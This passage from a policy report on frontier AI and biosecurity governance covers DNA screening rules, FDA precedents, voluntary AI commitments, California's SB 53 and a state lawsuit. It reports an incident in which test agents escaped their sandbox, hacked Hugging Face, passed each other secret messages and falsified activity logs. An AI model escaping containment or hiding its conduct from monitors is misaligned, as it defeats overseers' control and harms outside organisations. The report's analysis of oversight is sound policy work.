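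The Venter Institute's report had suggested using research grants to put pressure on suppliers, because federally funded researchers were important customers. President Biden's 2023 AI order took this approach, and also led to the reporting proposal for large training runs. A framework published under the order in April 2024 required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. The first requirements were due to take effect in April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's status in doubt, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

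The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, considers it stronger than the 2024 version in several respects:

- The government's standards agency, NIST, will verify screening software and test it, so the government relies less on companies' own assurances.
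- Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must generally refuse any job that verified software has not authorized.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

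Yet the policy, like the NIH guidelines in 1976, does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate in *A risk-based framework*, about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place without federal funding. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little financial reason to screen, and according to the policy, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A future president can also revise the policy.

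| | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy, fully in force from October 2027; bills pending in both houses of Congress | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering a law | No one | None |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Under the proposal, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

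The EU proposal would also have member states audit suppliers, focusing on the riskiest. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reported in August that British ministers might amend existing laws to require screening. It warned that British rules could have only a limited effect without coordination with other major centers of gene synthesis.

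A US statute would have effects abroad because American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins expect foreign suppliers to screen their orders if they must to keep those customers. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) summarizes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders.

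Much of the industry wants such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signers included the leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For a company that already screens, a legal duty to do so mainly raises costs for competitors that don't. This self-interest is a reason to examine the proposal's details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that AI tools could make list-based screening obsolete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department to review the screening rules every two years.

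### Three tests of the FDA's authority

The FDA has far more power over medical devices than any US agency has over frontier AI. Manufacturers generally need its permission to sell devices that carry significant risk, and the law counts some software as a device. But Congress wrote the main device law in 1976 with physical products in mind, and the agency has spent years learning how far it can adapt that law to newer products.

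In 2017, the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot program called *pre-certification*. The agency wanted to find out whether it could assess a software developer as a whole instead of concentrating on each product. A company with good practices on patient safety, quality and cybersecurity would get a quicker review for its software, or none at all for low-risk products. In return, the company would share data on how the software performed in use.

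The plan made sense for products that developers update every few weeks, but the statute required the FDA to decide whether each device was safe and effective, and did not let it judge the manufacturer instead. Several senators questioned the program's legal basis in 2018. The agency could run its tests only alongside an existing review process, which limited what it learned. In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the new approach would require a change in the law.

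A regulator that wanted to approve frontier developers based on their safety practices would face a similar obstacle if its statute covered only individual models. The pilot was still useful because it revealed the missing legal power before the FDA had built a whole system that depended on it, but it took five years and produced no lasting program.

The FDA had more success with a narrower problem. Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain their software on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another review. In 2019, the agency suggested approving some changes in advance. The manufacturer would submit a *predetermined change control plan* describing the intended changes, how the company would test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approved the plan along with the device, the company could make those changes without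 another review.

Congress wrote this idea into a statute in December 2022. The short provision lets the FDA approve such plans and leaves most of the technical detail to the agency, which published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The agency can revise the guidance as testing methods improve without changing the manufacturer's right to rely on an approved plan, which comes from the statute.

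The FDA may not have needed the new provision, because it had already accepted a change plan for AI-guided heart ultrasound software in 2020. But that decision covered only one product. The statute gave manufacturers generally a secure basis for investing in such plans, and it spared the agency an argument over whether it could waive a review that the older law required.

Many hospitals and commercial laboratories design tests that they perform only in-house, such as genetic tests for rare diseases. The FDA had long said that these *laboratory-developed tests* were medical devices, but it generally chose not to enforce the device rules against them. As the tests became more complex and more widely used, the agency grew worried about inaccurate results. In May 2024, it issued a regulation that would have phased in enforcement over four years.

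Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck the regulation down. The judge, citing *Loper Bright*, held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and not a device, so the statute gave the FDA no authority over it. In the court's view, neither the notice-and-comment process nor the FDA's decades of asserting its interpretation could substitute for authority from Congress. The FDA did not appeal, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

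A bill called the VALID Act would have created a new system of oversight for these tests. Its supporters had tried to attach it to the December 2022 spending law, which also authorized change plans for devices, but Congress left it out. A separate federal law still requires laboratories to meet quality standards, but not to show the government that a new test correctly identifies the disease it is meant to detect.

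## How voluntary commitments and guidance have worked for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers have worked mainly under their own promises and governments' advice, whereas the FDA had an existing device law that it could apply more broadly. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls such promises the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems. The first large set dates from July 2023, so there is now a record to examine.

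### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what all 16 companies could show by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, staying close to the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, whether it had a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately answered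 every question for each company. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

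| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models through red-teaming | 35% |
| Use AI on problems such as disease and climate change | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

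The two figures for model weights differ because the paper gives Palantir no points in the text but full points in a table. Protecting the weights ranks last under both figures. The labeling score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image tools got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

Companies followed the commitments most closely where disclosure also helped them sell a product. All 16 companies described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger the commitments listed, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

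A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company may keep quiet about its security because details would help thieves. This explanation is less convincing for flaw reporting, where eight companies scored zero. A reward program works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that never mentions one probably doesn't have one.

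Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal, because the commitments set no threshold for how much was enough.

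The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because every company in the study had signed them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. But the members were some of the largest developers, and their practices may already have matched the commitments before they signed.

Other scorecards measure companies against the graders' idea of good practice instead of the companies' own promises. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no developer an overall grade above C+ in its December 2025 edition. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by some of the same researchers as the White House study, reported that month that average scores had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Changes to its questions and to the list of companies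 may explain part of that drop. These grades suggest that the industry has a lot of room to improve, but they aren't evidence that companies broke their commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

The commitments developers signed in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they included a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

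Sixteen companies signed at first, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. By late 2025, METR's list of published frameworks covered 12 companies. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with only a draft, then missed its own target for a final version by about three months.

The promises about openness caused disputes too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and had called the early version experimental. The commitments didn't define when a model counts as released, so both sides could claim to be right.

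Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters more, but outsiders can hardly check whether the company keeps it, because the company decides what risk is intolerable, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

### How developers write and rewrite safety frameworks

In most frameworks, the developer names a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it describes a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger security or tighter limits on use before release. Senior executives usually make the final decision, with some oversight from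 the board.

These documents have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not confirmed this. The precaution cost money and blocked some legitimate requests, so it is better evidence of compliance than a published promise.

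Yet Anthropic had changed its security standard about a week earlier so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. The change may have been a sensible clarification, since no company can easily stop a determined employee with high-level access, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened some of their voluntary safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracked. It also added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Its new policy promised regular risk reports and separated what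 Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and list what had changed. A company needs less procedure than this to change an ordinary promise, but the policy did not require public consultation or a minimum notice period, and no outsider could veto a change.

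Some revision is desirable as the technology changes. But the clause in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause both stem from the expectation that competitors will continue if the company stops. Each company's promise is therefore weakest when keeping it would hurt the company most. A law covering all the leading developers would remove much of that problem, at least within one country.

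### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed how much its models were helping with research. METR reviewed the report and concluded that it understated the speed-up.

In a separate assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the extra speed to AI's help with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current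 models.

On a favorable reading, the voluntary framework worked as it should. Anthropic wrote down a warning sign in advance, gave an outside evaluator access to internal data, and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic then declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for undeniable evidence. No regulator had to order any of this, and few agencies could have assembled the expertise so quickly.

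The critical reading starts with the August report, Anthropic's official account of the danger until METR criticized it. Anthropic chose the threshold, decided when it had met it, and redacted key evidence from METR's assessment. It also used wording that did not concede that current models had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had refused METR access, the public might still have only the August report.

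Anthropic made the announcement in a registration filing for a planned public share sale, which complicates both readings. US securities law makes a company liable to investors for serious misstatements in these filings, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to be accurate about how fast its technology was changing. The episode is good evidence for outside review, but weaker evidence that a developer will correct itself when it has no such filing to make.

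### The government's testing framework

The executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for testing models before release. In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count and whether the arrangement was "truly voluntary after all", according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

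A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration's framework for testing AI models was finished but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House kept the framework private even though, unlike its benchmarks and thresholds, it is not classified. The White House still had not published the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

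There are good reasons to keep cyber benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and publishing the tasks might help attackers. Secrecy about other parts of the process, such as review schedules and procedures for disputing results, is harder to defend because they reveal nothing about how to break into a network.

It is also unclear which companies take part. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that representatives of more than ten companies, also including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, discussed the framework at the White House on August 4. Attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to handing over its next model, and the White House would not say when companies would start using the framework.

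The framework's scope is narrow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure models' ability to hack. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons could therefore fall outside the framework. Presidential advisers also told the companies that, for now, the government would not test models whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can recall the weights after release.

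Company behavior changed most visibly before officials had finished the framework. In mid-June, Anthropic took down its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in response to an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved some users individually.

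The Anthropic case shows that an export order can affect more people than it legally covers. A company that can't reliably tell foreign nationals in the United States from Americans may have to withdraw a product from everyone, so the government may be able to stop a domestic release without a licensing law.

In 高's account, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance system". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Parrillo found something similar among drug makers and banks, which follow advice because the same government holds other powers over them. But unlike the FDA's guidance, which drug makers can read, this framework is not available to developers' customers, smaller competitors or the public.

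Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used and to question the basis for the order to Anthropic. They wanted Congress to set clear public rules. Secret pressure can get quick results, but it makes it hard to tell whether officials are treating companies equally or looking for the right dangers. Responsibility was also unclear because the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce led the work jointly.

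### The September accord

On September 29, the White House added a set of publicly reported promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors would assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports.

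The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including audits. But the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

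The audits could still matter if companies publish the results. An audit that goes only to a board committee may help directors control their executives, but it gives outsiders nothing new to check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. If it does, the agreement could become a first draft of binding rules.

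### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 such countries and the EU. It identifies 101 instruments that deal with general-purpose AI, of which 20 were hard law. The other 81 included guidance, national strategies and bills that had not passed. Of the individual provisions, 22% were binding.

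The survey leaves out company promises, so it understates how much governance is voluntary. It also leaves out defense and national security. The researchers chose jurisdictions for variety and for languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

Governments have asked for AI testing much more often than they have required it. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, only six were binding, and 90 let organizations assess themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them. Schwab and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether a South Korean law does the same.

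Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The British government's AI Security Institute does some of the most advanced testing anywhere, on models that companies choose to submit. It could warn a developer of a serious danger, but it has no statutory power to stop a model's release.

A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers haven't signed it.

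Japan is the best example in favor of relying on soft measures. Its soft measures cover all four areas in the survey (assessing risks, testing, banning certain uses and reporting serious incidents), and it has no binding law specifically on general-purpose AI. A broader 2025 law promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties.

Other laws and companies' relationships with the government reinforce Japan's AI guidance. In June 2023, the country's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent and said it might take further action, which it could do because the data protection law already applied. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires testing before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The requirement binds only companies that sell to the government, but many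 companies want to do so.

Custom may also affect whether companies follow guidance. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of security guidance on telecommunications suppliers, whose target everyone understood although the text never named it.

One interview can't establish how widely companies comply, and the study recorded what each text says rather than what companies do. The habit may also be hard to transfer. A Japanese telecommunications company depends on its ministry for years, while a frontier developer in California may have little at stake in Japan beyond the market itself. Japan's approach probably works better on companies that use powerful models than on those that build them.

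### How the record compares with the four tests of sufficiency

Soft measures are enough only if companies follow them even when doing so is a real burden, the public can check the results, the arrangement lasts, and it reaches companies that would not volunteer. The record on the first condition is mixed. Anthropic's stronger protections in 2025 show that a company can accept a burden to keep a promise. But Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies seem to keep their commitments most reliably when the burden is moderate and their competitors bear a similar one.

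The public has mostly been unable to check whether companies follow soft measures. The best study of the White House commitments had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to go beyond published information. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done about each commitment. This would not be difficult, since Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Someone independent would still need to confirm that the companies had taken those actions.

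The 2023 commitments lasted longer than the executive order that followed them, because nobody formally withdrew them when Trump revoked the order. This is a modest achievement, since companies faced no penalty for breaking them. Developers have rewritten the more specific promises in their safety frameworks several times. Vague commitments may last longer because a company can usually leave both its conduct and the text unchanged.

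The most serious weakness is incomplete coverage. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first seven companies to sign commitments in 2023, but neither is listed as a signer of the 2026 accord. The federal testing framework excludes downloadable models, and the next company to reach the frontier doesn't have to sign anything. Some developers recognize the problem. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, much as some DNA manufacturers want mandatory screening, and would let the government block the release of high-risk models, according to 高.

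## What the first frontier AI statutes have done

A statute can bind companies that would not have signed a voluntary commitment. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, has applied to the largest developers since January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. In Europe, the AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

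### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

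- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.
- Publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
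- Report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

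A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

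The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers to the authorities, and large developers must give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalties section doesn't mention these developers.

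SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety or require outside audits. A developer does not need the state's permission to release a model, and no state agency can use the law to stop a release.

### Making companies keep their own promises

By 2025, the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the law's opening findings but said that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. It therefore required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and made failure to follow it punishable.

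This goes further than the FTC's power over deceptive claims because a large developer must make commitments on all ten subjects and can face a penalty for its first breach.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments several times since the law took effect. In February, the group argued that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework.

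A second accusation, in September, was easier to check. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers.

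OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have had an unpublished internal assessment, and only a court could decide whether it had broken the law. But anyone could compare the framework with the documents OpenAI released with its models, and the attorney general could take the complaint to court.

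The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 makes it harder for companies to quietly ignore a promise, but fear of penalties gives them a reason to promise less or use vaguer language.

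Developers have still made some burdensome commitments despite fear of penalties. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyber abilities and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 did not specify where OpenAI should set that threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for the three states because AI changes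 too fast for prescriptive rules.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. This saves developers from checking the same event against three definitions, but any incident the definition leaves out is left out in all three states. Researchers will also learn less about the laws' effects. Kesari could compare the effects of breach-notification laws partly because the states had written them differently.

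### The July 2026 incident and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

This was the kind of event that many people would expect an AI safety law to cover. But SB 53 recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

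- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The model must do this "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

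At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

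Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the answer was "far from clear". The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, but apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the actual harm fell far short of the mass injury or damage the law describes.

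Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting the incident. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. There is also a good argument that the incident did demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk, because the law's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and the agents had done both on a small scale. The state's reading was reasonable when Snow gave it, but a court could have disagreed.

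The uncertainty is itself a problem, because a developer has to decide whether an event shows deception and increased risk before the state has seen any evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to provide that evidence. A report would also have given the state very little information. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't require the developer to say when it noticed the problem or whether there had been earlier warnings.

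The public learned much more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than it would have from a mandatory report, because mandatory reports are exempt from California's public records law. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate.

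The duty to summarize internal risk assessments might have given the state some warning, since it applies before anyone is harmed, but it covers only assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty can discourage companies from assessing risks thoroughly. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring each company to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, but the company decides how demanding that description is.

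### Would a stronger law have caught it?

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

This is plausible. SB 1047's reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of a developer's controls, so the state would not have needed to show deception. But the event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so a similar argument might have arisen. The audits could have made more difference, since an independent auditor might have noticed the irregular activity in May.

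Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

OpenAI had opposed both bills but changed its position after the attack. On August 21, it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring proof of deception or of a risk of mass casualties, but it would leave out many other dangers, such as a model sabotaging safety research inside the company that built it.

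The request came ten days before the legislative session ended. By mid-September, Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), and he had until September 30 to act on the rest of the year's bills. The debate over frontier AI continued in late October, when legislators questioned AI executives and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, was still urging California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

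### California's suit under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that long predate modern AI, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A *public nuisance* interferes with rights that a whole community shares, such as safe streets or clean water.

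The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could hack and might behave unpredictably. It alleges that OpenAI still removed protections during testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict controls while failing to follow its internal policies.

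The state alleges that this was part of a pattern. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

Bonta wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations.

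OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. In a longer version of the statement, he added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

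Other developers have disclosed similar breakouts. That supports OpenAI's claim that the technical problem is difficult, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ran risky tests without adequate monitoring. If the problem was well known, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it.

Bonta thinks older law is enough to hold OpenAI responsible. He said companies must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple." The suit shows that general law can cover conduct that a specialized statute does not. General law applies to unreleased models, and the state doesn't have to show that the attack fits one of SB 53's four categories. The California Legislature preserved this option by stating that SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws.

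But the suit also shows that relying on an old law leaves a court much to decide. The state must persuade a judge that the testing was unfair or that it threatened a right shared by the public. OpenAI can reply that the attack reached five customer datasets at one company and injured nobody.

Earlier nuisance cases had mixed results. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint, and other California cities and counties later joined. The companies agreed to pay $305 million, but not until 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law too far.

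The remedy is also uncertain. Four hundred penalties of $2,500 would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. An order to change testing practices would matter much more to OpenAI, but the state would have to specify which practices must change, or risk a court finding the order too vague to enforce, as happened to the FTC in *LabMD*.

The number of incidents is the best evidence that SB 53 was too narrow. California learned of more than 80 losses of control only because a public attack led to an investigation. If the law had required developers to report each one, officials might have been able to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even if Bonta wins, the judgment will apply to OpenAI and won't require other developers to report anything. Older law may be enough to punish one company after an incident, but California needs a broader statute if it wants regular warnings from all developers.

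### The EU AI Act's route to enforcement

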